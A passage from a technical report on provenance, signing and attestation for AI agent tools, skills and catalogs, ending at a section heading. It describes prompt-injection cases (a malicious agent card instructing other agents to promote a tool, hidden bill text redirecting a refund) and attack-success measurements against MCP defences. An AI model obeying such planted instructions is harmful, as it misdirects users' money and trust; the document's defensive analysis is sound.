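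## Signatures and publisher identity

A digest can show the company that the payments firm's files have changed since March, but not whether the firm or an intruder changed them. A signature can help distinguish the two if the company knows which key belongs to the firm and exactly what the signature covers. In the formats agents use, these conditions tend to be less reliably met than the cryptography is sound.

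### The Trust Manifest

In AI Catalog, each entry for an agent, MCP server, skill or dataset can have a Trust Manifest. The manifest's only required field is an identity for the item, which must match the entry's identifier. Publishers can add links to "attestations", such as an audit report or proof of who the publisher is, and a "provenance" list of what the item came from. They can also name the trust rules they follow, link to a privacy policy and sign the manifest.

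Suppose the payments firm owns the domain pay.example and lists its refund server in a catalog. With web addresses shortened, the entry could look like this:

```
{
  "identifier": "did:web:pay.example:refunds",
  "displayName": "Refund server",
  "mediaType": "application/mcp-server+json",
  "url": "pay.example/refunds.json",
  "trustManifest": {
    "identity": "did:web:pay.example:refunds",
    "attestations": [{
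      "type": "SOC2-Type2",
      "uri": "pay.example/audit.pdf",
      "mediaType": "application/pdf"
    }],
    "signature": "eyJhbGciOi..."
  }
}
```

The firm produces the signature in four steps:

1. Take the manifest without its signature field.
2. Put it into a canonical form.
3. Sign the resulting bytes with the firm's private key.
4. Store the result in the signature field.

To check the signature, a client repeats the first two steps, finds the firm's public key through the identity field, and tests the signature against the bytes. The draft makes this check optional, and clients may ignore Trust Manifests altogether.

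Here the signature covers the identity and the link to the audit report. It doesn't cover the report itself, because the firm left out the report's digest, which is also optional. It doesn't cover the rest of the entry either, including the address of the file that describes the server.

### A valid signature on a changed entry

Suppose an intruder breaks into a registry that redistributes the firm's catalog and changes the "url" field to point to a description of the intruder's payments server. The client canonicalises the manifest and gets the same bytes as before, because the changed field is outside the manifest. The signature is still valid and the identity still matches the identifier, so the host connects the agent to the intruder's server. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* warns of this weakness.

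The firm can close the gap by adding a digest of the server file to the manifest:

```
"provenance": [{
  "relation": "publishedFrom",
  "sourceId": "pay.example/refunds.json",
  "sourceDigest": "sha256:9f86d0..."
}]
```

If the intruder now changes the address or the file, the client's download won't match the digest, and the intruder can't correct the digest without breaking the signature. In its guidance on signing AI models, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) uses the term "integrity claim" for an identified party's attestation that an artifact has a particular digest. Without the digest, the firm's signed manifest contains no such claim about the server file.

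The rules for these digests still have problems. *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (ARD; Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026), a related draft for searching catalogs, defines the "sourceDigest" field as the digest of the source, while AI Catalog tells clients to compare it with the item they downloaded. The source and the download are identical when a firm publishes a file unchanged, but a dataset derived from another dataset would fail the check even if nobody had tampered with it. AI Catalog's own plugin examples also use SHA-1, an older hash function whose digests the draft requires clients to reject.

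The manifest also has no standard field for a version number, an issue date or an expiry date. An intruder could therefore restore last year's server file and its manifest. If that version had a security flaw, the agent would be exposed to it again, even though the signature and digest both matched.

For an MCP server, even a current digest covers only the file that describes the server. The server sends its tool definitions later, over a live connection, and they could differ from anything in the file.

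### Finding the right key

The form of the identity determines where a client looks for the key. The example uses a type of decentralized identifier (DID) that points to a document on the publisher's domain containing its keys. An ordinary web address can point directly to a list of keys. A SPIFFE identity belongs to a running program, and a service inside the organisation supplies the key. A client can also get the key from a domain's DNS records or its website certificate.

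Publishers often keep their keys on the same web server as the catalog. Anyone who breaks into that server can change the catalog, replace the key and sign the result. specification.website used to sign its catalog this way but removed the signature because it added no protection. It recommends signing only if clients have stored the key in advance or if the key is somewhere an intruder on the web server can't reach, such as a signed DNS record.

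This criticism is right about catalogs that clients fetch directly from the publisher, since the encrypted connection already shows which domain sent them. A signature is more useful on a copy from a registry. Someone who breaks into the registry can't replace the key on pay.example, so the signature would expose any change to the manifest, including its digests.

Some identities don't lead to a key. AI Catalog's example of a signed entry has an identity that starts with "urn:", and the draft gives no way to find a key for that type of identity. Bu and colleagues avoid the problem by separating the item's name from the identity that leads to the key and requiring only that their domains agree. But this breaks AI Catalog's rule that the two must be identical, so a publisher may be unable to satisfy both drafts.

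### What registries check

Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* lists how to verify that a tool is safe to connect to as one of three questions agents need to answer about outside tools. ARD can supply evidence about a tool's publisher, but it can't establish that the tool is safe. According to ARD's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the protocol itself verifies nothing, and trust comes from the registry that selects the entries and the client that checks them. A registry must confirm that a catalog is hosted on the domain it claims or is cryptographically linked to that domain. Unless the registry skips this check, an attacker with a different domain can't list a server under pay.example.

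Agent Community, which promotes a rival standard, objects that clients must trust the registry's copy and that a network of registries is only as secure as its weakest member. It proposes instead that clients connect directly to the server, which proves during the connection that it holds the private key for its domain. This gives better evidence of which server the client has reached, but does not show whether the server's tool descriptions are safe.

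The official MCP Registry requires publishers to prove control of the domain or GitHub account in a server's name. Domains are written in reverse, as in "example.pay/refunds". Entries can include the digest of a downloadable package, so the client can check the package before running it. These digests don't cover a remote server's tool definitions, which the registry doesn't store. The entry format also has no field for a publisher's signature. *Cartograph* (2026) notes that the registry leaves additional curation and security checks to the services that build on it.

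Few publishers have adopted AI Catalog so far. API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026) reports a search for catalogs on 43,834 domains, mostly those of companies that offer APIs. Among the 37,751 domains that had responded by 31 July 2026, the search found catalogs from only nine publishers. None fully met the specifications, although four passed ARD's official test. Two of the others failed because they used an identifier format that ARD had required until its developers changed it. API Evangelist judged Roboflow's catalog the best, but it too was incomplete, with a note that the signing key was still pending.

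Signing is also far from universal in ordinary software development, where the tools are much older. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion Git commits. According to the study, the signers tend to be security-conscious or prominent developers, so the share among typical skill authors could be lower.

### Signing MCP tool definitions

MCP has no standard place for a signature on a tool definition, but there are proposals to add one. Under the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), a provider signs each definition and gives it a fixed version. A changed definition needs a new version and the user's renewed approval. A signature alone doesn't settle what a tool has the authority to do. ETDI also makes a tool's permissions explicit and would check each call against a policy that can take the circumstances into account. The expenses company could use such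 a policy to block refunds above €500, even if the request came from a properly signed tool.

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing the messages as well. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual Internet-Draft, and it is not an adopted standard. Each server has a "passport" that ties its public key to its web address. The server signs every message together with the time and a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old message as new. It can also sign its tool definitions, and the client stores a digest of each definition to detect rug pulls.

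A body called a Trust Authority issues the passports. The draft defines five levels of trust:

| Level | Requirements |
|---|---|
| L0, None | No verification. A passport that the server signed itself always counts as L0. |
| L1, Signed | The server signs its messages, and any Trust Authority has issued its passport. |
| L2, Verified | The client already trusts the authority that issued the passport. |
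| L3, Strict | The server also signs its tool definitions, and the authority has checked that it controls its web address. |
| L4, Full | Client and server both identify themselves, the client checks for revoked passports in real time, and the authority has done a security audit. |

The name "Verified" could mislead users, because at L2 the authority doesn't yet have to check that the server controls its address. Safety is addressed only at L4, through an audit that can't cover every description the server sends afterwards. Sharif acknowledges that a signature shows who wrote a tool definition, but that a malicious operator can validly sign a poisoned one. The draft leaves detecting malicious descriptions to other tools.

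The draft's abstract describes signatures that cover the complete tool definition, but its glossary lists only the name, description, input schema and author's address. Developers should follow the abstract, because the behaviour hints can also be used in an attack, and a signature that omitted them wouldn't reveal that an intruder had changed them.

### The AttestMCP experiment

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, measured how well a proposed extension called AttestMCP blocks attacks. They ran 847 attack scenarios on five MCP servers with three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They compared the results with those of equivalent tools connected without MCP, then repeated the tests with AttestMCP.

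| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in fetched content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server misusing another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Prompts that a server sends to the host's model | not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The drop from 52.8% to 12.4% can't be attributed to signatures alone, because AttestMCP combines four main measures. Servers need a signed certificate for their capabilities, and every message carries a code that shows which server sent it. The host also labels prompts that come from a server, so that they don't look like the user's, and asks the user before data from one server can reach another. Maloyan and Namiot did not test the certificates and message codes separately from the other two measures.

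A separate comparison in the same study suggests that the last measure matters a great deal. When the host asked the user before data crossed between servers, the success rate of cross-server attacks fell from 61.3% to 31.7%, and task completion fell from 94.2% to 87.4%. Banning such transfers reduced attack success to 8.7%, but it also reduced task completion to 61.8%.

AttestMCP is supposed to ask the user by default, but its reported rate for cross-server attacks is 8.7%, the same as for a complete ban. Maloyan and Namiot don't explain why the rates match. If the main test used a ban, a company that wanted the same protection would have to accept many more unfinished tasks. The results also assume that users read each request carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot doubt that people would do so in practice.

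Most of the attacks that still succeeded used instructions in content that a legitimate server had fetched. In the expenses case, the text in the hotel bill would arrive in an authenticated message. AttestMCP also doesn't stop a server with a valid certificate from sending malicious content of its own.

### Signed agent cards and skills

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google released in 2025, lets one agent delegate tasks to another. Each agent publishes a card with its name, abilities and address, and an agent with a task to delegate puts the card's text into its context before choosing which agent to use. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that publishers may sign their cards and that the specification recommends that clients verify any signature.

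Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards. Two reviewers labelled 27 of them suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card promoted an agent called Einstein and contained an instruction for other agents to make it their top recommendation for cryptocurrency tools. If the publisher had signed the card, the signature would have been valid despite the instruction.

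*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, gives each skill a signed credential tied to one agent's identity. Another agent can't copy the credential and claim the skill as its own, because the identity wouldn't match. Clients also reject a skill that needs more permissions than the agent has. This is stricter than the author field in a SKILL.md file, which anyone can fill in, but the credential only covers the agent's identity and permissions, so a skill that needs only the permissions it declares could still give bad financial advice.

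### What a company can do with a signature

The main objection to all these schemes is that an attacker can sign malicious text as easily as an honest author signs harmless text. For this reason, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues treat provenance and the trustworthiness of content as separate properties. The objection is correct, but signatures are still useful because they let a company base decisions on who published the text.

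An allowlist is the simplest example. The expenses company can accept payment tools only from the firm it has a contract with. If tools must be signed, an attacker needs the firm's key to get past the list, whereas without signatures or some other check, entering the firm's name is enough. The list doesn't protect against a dishonest firm, but it excludes everyone the company has never dealt with, including most of the people who might publish a malicious tool.

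Signatures also make it easier to remove a bad publisher. If the few accounts behind ClawHavoc had needed verified signing identities, a host could have blocked everything they had signed, including copies on other sites. This works only if new identities are hard to get, because an attacker who can register a new domain for a few euros can start publishing again the next day.

The third benefit is accountability. If the payments firm signs a tool description that redirects refunds, the company can keep the signed description as evidence. AttestMCP's message codes depend on a secret key that lets anyone who can check a message also forge one. MCPS uses a private key that only the sender should have, so its signatures are better evidence in a dispute. The evidence still has to lead to a real person or company that can be held liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that A2A leaves the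 legal relationship between organisations outside the protocol.

Someone other than the publisher can also sign. *Cartograph* proposes that the operator of a tool index attest to the descriptions that agents search, whatever the publishers wrote. Similarly, the expenses company's security team could read each tool description and sign the text it approves. The host would then load only text with the team's signature. That signature would show that a reviewer had accepted the content, which the payments firm's own signature can't show, but it would be only as reliable as the review.

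Language models can help with that review, but their accuracy varies widely. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had nine models judge the 310 real agent cards. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards, along with 14 of the 282 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28, but also nearly half of the harmless cards. A company could use GPT-5.5 to pick out cards for a person to read, but Claude Haiku 4.5 would produce too many false alarms for that.

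### Stolen keys and lookalike names

If an attacker steals a publisher's private key, or gets malicious code into a product before the publisher signs it, signature checks still pass. According to HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, the backdoored libraries in the SolarWinds attack went undetected for months partly because they had a valid signature. A valid signature can even make matters worse by giving the software's users a reason to inspect it less closely.

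If a firm's signing key is stolen, the firm has to revoke it, and clients have to learn that it was revoked. Maloyan and Namiot propose that authorities revoke a stolen key within 4 hours in an emergency and within 24 hours otherwise, and that clients' revocation information be at most an hour old. Even in an emergency, a client could accept the attacker's signatures for about five hours after someone reports the theft, and nobody may notice it for weeks. In AI Catalog, a publisher can remove the stolen key from its domain, but this also invalidates every honest signature made with that key, so the firm would have to sign all its manifests again.

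An attacker can impersonate a publisher without stealing anything by registering a lookalike domain such as pay-example.com, publishing a catalog there and signing it with a key from that domain. Every check succeeds because the attacker controls the domain. The name checks in ARD and the MCP Registry stop someone from claiming pay.example itself, but they don't stop a person from misreading a similar name. Installation guides add to the risk. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 guides for MCP servers and found that 73% included instructions to run code directly from a GitHub address without an integrity check.

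An allowlist protects against lookalikes if software requires an exact identity match and the company got that identity from a reliable source, such as its contract with the publisher. If an employee copies the identity from a search result, the list could approve an attacker's server.

### When the signature is missing

An attacker who can't forge a signature can try deleting it. This is called a downgrade attack, and it works whenever the client accepts unsigned content. Signing is optional in both AI Catalog and A2A, which makes such attacks easy.

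Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes experimental software that checks signatures on agent cards using Sigstore, a public signing service. In its enforcement mode, the software blocks cards with invalid signatures but accepts unsigned cards, so that teams can start signing at their own pace. An attacker can therefore alter a signed card and get it accepted by removing the signature. The exception makes sense during a transition, but the check gives little protection until the exception ends.

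AttestMCP remembers which servers have used credentials before and warns the user if one stops. This helps with the payments firm's server, which the company already uses, but not with a malicious server that has never had credentials. MCPS has the client and server sign a record of the security options they agreed on, which exposes an intruder who tampers with that negotiation. A server that doesn't support MCPS signs nothing, so the client still needs a rule for unsigned servers. The company can refuse to use unsigned servers for a tool that sends money.

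### Who decides which keys count

Every scheme has a root of trust, a key or organisation that clients accept without further proof. Maloyan and Namiot compare three arrangements. A single central authority makes revocation easy, but everyone depends on it. In a web of trust, users vouch for one another, which is too complicated for most of them. Maloyan and Namiot prefer a federation in which companies such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains certify servers for their own products and recognise one another's certificates. A mistake by any member could then affect the other members' users, and the members would have to agree on how carefully to check applicants.

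Sharif lets anyone run a Trust Authority, which avoids dependence on a few vendors but requires each client to decide which authorities to trust. AI Catalog mostly relies on the domain name system, so whoever controls a domain can usually control the publisher identity tied to it. This is convenient for publishers but exposes them to impersonation if somebody hijacks the domain or they forget to renew it.

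The expenses company has a simpler option because it deals with only a few suppliers. It can get the payments firm's public key when the two sign their contract, store it in the host's settings and require a second employee to approve any replacement. An intruder who took over pay.example could still publish a new key, but the company's host wouldn't accept it. This doesn't scale to an agent that looks for new tools on the open web, because the agent has had no earlier contact with most of their publishers.

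## Build attestations, transparency logs and run-time receipts

A signature on a finished package doesn't show how the package was built, and it doesn't protect against someone who has stolen the publisher's key. Software developers have built systems to address both problems. The Update Framework and Sigstore limit the damage from stolen keys, while in-toto and SLSA cover the steps that turn source code into a package.

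### Stolen keys and old versions

The Update Framework (TUF) assumes that attackers will occasionally break into a registry. It divides the registry's signing power among four roles, as Nesbitt describes:

- The root role decides which keys are valid for the other roles. Its keys stay offline, and several holders have to sign.
- The targets role signs the list of files and their digests.
- The snapshot role signs the version number of the current list.
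- The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement that the snapshot is up to date. Only its key has to be online.

Suppose a skill registry uses TUF, and an intruder takes over its web server and timestamp key. The intruder can't add a skill or change a digest without the targets key. The intruder also can't restore last year's expenses skill, which has a known security flaw, because clients reject a snapshot with a lower version number than the last one they saw. An intruder who lacked the timestamp key couldn't hide new releases for long either, because the last timestamp would soon expire. AI Catalog's signed manifests lack this protection. TUF's specification is in its 1.0 series.

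TUF wouldn't have stopped the malicious skills on ClawHub, because their authors uploaded them normally and the registry would have listed their digests like any other skill's.

Sigstore does away with the publisher's long-lived key. The signer is usually a workflow, an automated script that builds and publishes a package on a service such as GitHub Actions. It signs in four steps:

1. GitHub gives the running workflow an identity token that names the repository and the workflow.
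2. The workflow creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the key to the workflow and expires within minutes.
4. The workflow signs the package, enters the signature in a transparency log and discards the private key.

A private key stolen the day after signing is useless to the thief. Trail of Bits' *Are we PEP 740 yet?* lists this resistance to loss and theft as an advantage of the design. A transparency log is a public record that allows additions but no later changes. It shows that the workflow signed while the certificate was valid, and publishers can search it for releases they didn't make. PyPI (2024) expects the log to help even if someone compromises PyPI itself. But an entry in the log doesn't stop anyone from installing a package, so someone has to monitor the log. Sigstore is a set of services and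 tools with separate version numbers.

With Sigstore, the expenses company doesn't need the payments firm's key, but it must know the exact name of the firm's repository, because a lookalike repository can get an equally valid certificate.

### Recording each step

With in-toto, a project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps for producing a release, the keys authorized to sign for each step, and the files each step may take from the one before. Whoever performs a step signs a record of its inputs and outputs. A client can then check for an unbroken chain from the source code to the downloaded file. The current format for in-toto's signed statements is version 1.

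Nesbitt applies the method to three well-known attacks. An attacker who had become a maintainer of the compression tool xz put a backdoor in the release archive but not in the public repository. A layout that required the two to match would have exposed the extra files, provided the attacker couldn't also sign a new layout. In another attack, someone altered a script from the testing company Codecov after it was built, and a rule linking the distributed file to the build's output would have caught the change. The SolarWinds attackers controlled the build server and would probably have had its key too, so the layout would have had to require matching results from two independent builders to stop them.

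SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades how much a reader can rely on the record of a build. SLSA's *Build* defines these levels:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record of the build process | Catches mistakes, but anyone can easily forge the record |
| L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | Exposes tampering after the build |
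| L3 | The service also keeps builds from influencing one another or reaching the signing key | Prevents tampering during the build |

In November, SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2, the current version, which adds a Source Track for threats to the writing, review and management of source code. A source attestation can record who made a change and whether the repository's review rules applied to it.

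### One package from repository to installed copy

The Python package cMCP is a gateway that an agent connects to as it would to an MCP server. The package's PyPI page, *cMCP*, lists the evidence for version 0.2.0. Someone who wants to trace the installed copy back to its source can check the following:

1. **Source.** The release comes from a commit whose identifier starts with 572ba84. A SLSA source attestation could show who reviewed that commit, but the page lists none.
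2. **Build.** A machine hosted by GitHub ran the workflow "release.yml" when the developers issued the release. The attestation names the repository, the commit and the workflow.
3. **Signature.** The attestation is an in-toto statement that contains the file's SHA-256 digest. Sigstore's log has it as entry 1804446705.
4. **Upload.** PyPI verifies attestations when it receives them and rejects any that fail.
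5. **Installation.** The company computes the digest of its own copy and compares it with the attested one. It also checks that the certificate names the expected repository and workflow.

The attestation links the file to the workflow that published it, but it isn't a full SLSA record of the build. It also lists the repository as private, so outsiders could then see which commit the file came from but couldn't read the commit itself. The project has since made its code public.

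The program may download more code after installation. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, warns of MCP servers that install dependencies when they start, which makes every start a new supply-chain risk. With a remote server like the payments firm's, the company never receives a package, so it can't perform the last step.

### Valid provenance on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications. This took them six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malicious versions carried valid build provenance that named the correct repository, workflow and branch. SLSA (2026) describes the attestations as indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages.

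The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's repository. A misconfigured workflow automatically ran the proposed code, which planted files in a cache that the release workflow also used. The release workflow loaded those files the next time it ran. The malicious code then read the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish the packages and sign their provenance. The worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the AI company Mistral.

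npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, although some reports described the packages' provenance as Level 3. A Level 3 service would have stopped the code in the proposal from planting files that another build would use. Checking for the expected workflow would not have helped, because the attackers hijacked that workflow. An independent rebuild from the same source would have produced different files and exposed the attack. TanStack could also have set an alert for packages published by failed runs, since both release runs failed after the malware had published its packages.

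A different attack hit Red Hat's cloud service packages on 1 June. getcommit.dev's *OIDC Provenance Didn’t Save TanStack or Red Hat* reports that someone took over a GitHub account, added commits outside the project's normal history and triggered the existing release workflow. The attacker republished 32 packages with credential-stealing malware, again with valid attestations. A rule that accepted only reviewed commits from the main branch might have helped here, but it would not have helped TanStack, where the release workflow started from legitimate source code.

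Automated publishing had removed the step where a person might have noticed the attack. AppSec Santa (2026) quotes TanStack's postmortem, which describes the setup as having "no per-publish review". npm now offers staged publishing, which requires someone to approve a release with a second login factor. getcommit.dev, a vendor, recommends it for this reason. Approval is only useful if that person examines the package, but it would at least have interrupted the six-minute attack.

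### How many packages have attestations, and who checks them

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages on npm, PyPI and the Rust and Ruby registries have an attestation for their latest release, depending on the registry. Adoption is much higher among active projects. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and found provenance on at least one release of 43% of those from npm and 40% of those from PyPI. PyPI (2025) counts more than 50,000 projects that publish through workflows with short-lived identities. These accounted for over 20% of files uploaded that year.

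Far less is known about how many users verify the evidence. npm's *Viewing package provenance* describes verification as a separate step after the download. The package manager pnpm has an optional setting that blocks a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found it switched on in 4,516 public GitHub repositories. The count excludes private projects and other tools, so it doesn't give a share of all installations.

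The setting can also block legitimate releases. When Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, the setting blocked 16, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. Among recently updated packages, it blocked 7.6%.

The setting also offers limited protection. Only 17.5% of the attacked npm packages in a census of malware advisories had earlier evidence for it to compare with. Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the setting by adding evidence, because it compares the kinds of evidence and not the identities in it. Refusing every release less than a day old would have blocked 36 of the 41 malicious releases in these attacks, and this doesn't require attestations.

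Comparing identities is stricter but currently produces too many alarms. A rule that alerts on any change in the full signing identity flagged 75.8% of packages with at least two Sigstore-signed releases, mainly because certificates name the Git branch or tag, and a tag normally changes with each release. A company can avoid many of these alarms by comparing only the repository and workflow.

Rebuilding a package independently is the most demanding check. Solarin and colleagues tried this using only information that the registries provide or link to. Of the rebuilds that finished, between 53% and 87% matched the published package, depending on the registry, ignoring differences in timestamps and in certain files that don't affect how the code runs. The biggest obstacle was finding the commit each package came from. A failed match therefore usually indicates missing records and only rarely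 an attack.

### What carries over to skills and knowledge files

TUF and Sigstore work with any file, so a registry could use both for skills without changing the Agent Skills format. SLSA's build levels matter less, because publishing a skill usually means copying a folder. This also makes independent verification much easier than for compiled software. If the publisher of the expenses skill recorded the commit, anyone could download that commit and compare it with the published folder file by file. Scripts that need compiling, and dependencies that the skill downloads, would still need their own build records.

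The Source Track is more useful for these files because an attacker would add an instruction by changing the text. A source attestation could show that a second person had approved the latest edit to SKILL.md, but not whether that person recognised what the edit would make an agent do.

For the rate file, in-toto could make it much harder to forge Keller's review. The finance department could sign a layout in which an agent drafts the file, Keller reviews it, and a workflow publishes it. Keller would sign the review with a separate key, and the host would reject a file without that signature. An attacker who changed the rate to €4.00 would then need Keller's key or Keller's mistaken approval.

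When an agent writes a knowledge file, the process resembles a software build, with the travel policy as source code and the rate file as the product. An attestation could list the policy's digest and the model's version. But a second run of the model may word the file differently, so a mismatch between the two files' digests wouldn't be evidence of tampering. A reviewer would have to compare the meaning of the two files, which can't be done with digests.

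A compiled program follows fixed rules on the user's machine, whereas the effect of a skill's written instructions depends on the model that reads them and on everything else in its context. An instruction to forward receipts could be harmless on its own but harmful next to another skill that changes the destination. Complete build records for both skills would not reveal the combination.

### TRACE and Confidential MCP

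Build records end when a program starts. To record what happens afterwards, AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the Technology Innovation Institute and the confidential computing company OPAQUE developed TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it had accepted the specification from OPAQUE.

A TRACE record for the expenses agent might include the fields below, which follow the example in *TRACE*:

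```
{
  "runtime": {
    "platform": "amd-sev-snp",
    "measurement": "sha384:c9e4b1..."
  },
  "policy": {
    "bundle_hash": "sha256:b2c3d4...",
    "enforcement_mode": "enforce"
  },
  "tool_transcript": {
    "hash": "sha256:d4e5f6...",
    "call_count": 3
  },
  "build_provenance": {
    "slsa_level": 2,
    "digest": "sha256:e5f6a7..."
  }
}
```

The "runtime" field depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps a program's memory hidden from the machine's operator. The processor computes a digest (the "measurement") of the code it loads there and signs this digest with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An auditor can check the signature without trusting the operator. To interpret the measurement, the auditor also has to know what value the approved code should produce.

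Confidential MCP is a pattern for applying this to tool calls, and cMCP is its open-source implementation. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, explains how it works. For the €48 refund, the steps would be:

1. When the gateway starts, the processor measures its code and the company's rules for tool calls, then signs the result.
2. The agent sends its "send_payment" call to the gateway instead of directly to the payments firm.
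3. The gateway checks the call against the rules and allows it, blocks it or removes part of it.
4. The gateway adds the call and the decision to a log in which each entry is linked to the previous one by a hash.
5. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a record with a key that never leaves the protected environment.

An administrator secretly replacing the rules would change the measurement, and editing the log would break the hash chain or the signature. Ordinary logs lack this protection because whoever runs the software can rewrite them.

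Siddique, who works for OPAQUE, acknowledges that the evidence shows which rules were loaded but not whether they were good, and that it assumes the attacker has no physical access to the machine. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers used a device that cost less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems. Someone with such a key could sign false statements about what code is running, so the company would still have to trust whoever has access to the data centre.

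The payments firm's server is also outside the protected environment. The record can show that the gateway allowed a call to "send_payment", but it would still be correct if the server sent the money elsewhere and returned "Sent €48.00". Extending attestation to the server is planned for a later phase. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) proposes a separate MCP extension for deciding which servers and tools a host may use, after finding the same lack of control with Google's email and calendar servers.

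*cMCP (Confidential MCP)* describes a software mode that produces signed records with no hardware evidence, and an "advisory" setting that logs forbidden calls but lets them through. Even when a signature is valid, an auditor has to check which mode and setting were in use.

### What a receipt can leave out

Receipts don't need special hardware. In *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, ordinary software signs a receipt for each decision about a tool call. The draft is unusually clear about how people could misread these receipts.

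An "allow" receipt shows that the software permitted a call. The call may have failed or never run, so proving execution requires another receipt afterwards. Even a chain of genuine receipts may be incomplete. If an operator has 50 receipts and deletes the last two, which may be the ones an investigator needs, the remaining 48 are still correctly signed and linked. The gap can be detected only if the operator had already signed the total count and the last hash, and stored them somewhere it can't change them. A public transparency log could hold them, and Siddique reports that the developers of cMCP are working on adding one.

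A receipt may also contain supporting evidence, such as a claim that the finance department confirmed the rate. Farley warns that the receipt's signer controls all of this evidence. A reader should count the claim as independent only if the finance department signed it and the reader got the key to verify that signature from somewhere other than the receipt.

Most receipts also omit the reason for an action. Suppose hidden text in the hotel bill makes the agent send the €48 to an attacker's account. If the company's rules allow any payment under €500, the gateway permits the call and issues a valid receipt. cMCP's transcript entries list the tool, the class of data and the decision, and Farley's format forbids including the inputs, so neither receipt would show the attacker's account number. A receipt in Farley's format can contain a digest of the inputs, which the company could use to prove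 that its saved copy of the request was authentic.

*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026), another individual draft, tries to add the missing reason by linking a record of the payment to a record of where the agent got the belief it acted on, including whether that source was in quarantine. An investigator could then trace the payment back to the hotel bill. Because the agent's software may misreport the source, the draft treats its statement as a claim until a verifier checks it against the agent's memory records.

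In these systems, only the rules can prevent harm. A rule that allowed refunds only to accounts in the payroll system would have blocked the theft even if the gateway had kept no records. The receipt would let an outside auditor confirm that this rule was in force, which matters to companies that answer to regulators or business partners. Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, notes that a TRACE record doesn't prove a model's decisions were correct, safe or legal.

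Build attestations have already helped investigators in this way. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that when attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, responders could reconstruct the malicious activity because the project used attestations and published through a workflow. Similar records could help the expenses company narrow a search through thousands of payments to the sessions that used a particular server or set of rules, but they wouldn't recover the money.

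## Content Credentials applied to text and agent inputs

The expenses agent also reads files that never pass through a software registry, such as the hotel's bill or a photograph of a receipt. Content Credentials is a standard for recording where such files came from, and it began with pictures. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica released the first consumer camera with the feature in October 2023, and Adobe's editing programs and image generators attach credentials too. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The current specification is version 2.4, from April 2026.

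### What a credential contains

C2PA (2026) sets out the core design in version 2.3, dated 5 January. The program that produces a file, such as a camera's software or a PDF editor, creates the credential in four steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera model, the edits so far or the use of AI.
2. It computes a digest of the file and adds this as another assertion. The digest leaves out the credential itself and can leave out other parts, such as a photograph's location data.
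3. It lists all the assertions in a record called the claim.
4. It signs the claim and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.

Software called a validator checks the credential. A credential is "valid" if it hasn't changed since signing, and "trusted" if the signer's certificate also leads back to an issuer that the validator accepts. The validator checks the file's digest separately. It doesn't check whether the assertions are true, because C2PA's principles leave that to the reader. A signer can include assertions it gathered from elsewhere, and the specification doesn't attribute these to the signer.

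C2PA maintains an official list of accepted issuers, and Quinn (2025) describes the plan to freeze an older, interim list on 1 January 2026. The official list covers certificates for hardware and software, so a "trusted" credential on the company's rate file might identify the program that saved the file, but not the finance department. To recognise the department, the company would have to add the department's certificate to the validator's settings. The specification allows private lists like this and compares them to an address book.

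A file made from other files can cite them as ingredients. If an agent drafts the rate file from a signed travel policy, the drafting software must validate the policy's credential, record the outcome and include it in the new file's credential. This is better evidence than the "sources" field in the Open Knowledge Format, where the writer can type anything. The software may remove some of the policy's assertions, for instance to protect someone's privacy, but it must record the removal. It must not remove the edit history or the policy's digest.

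### Credentials in text files

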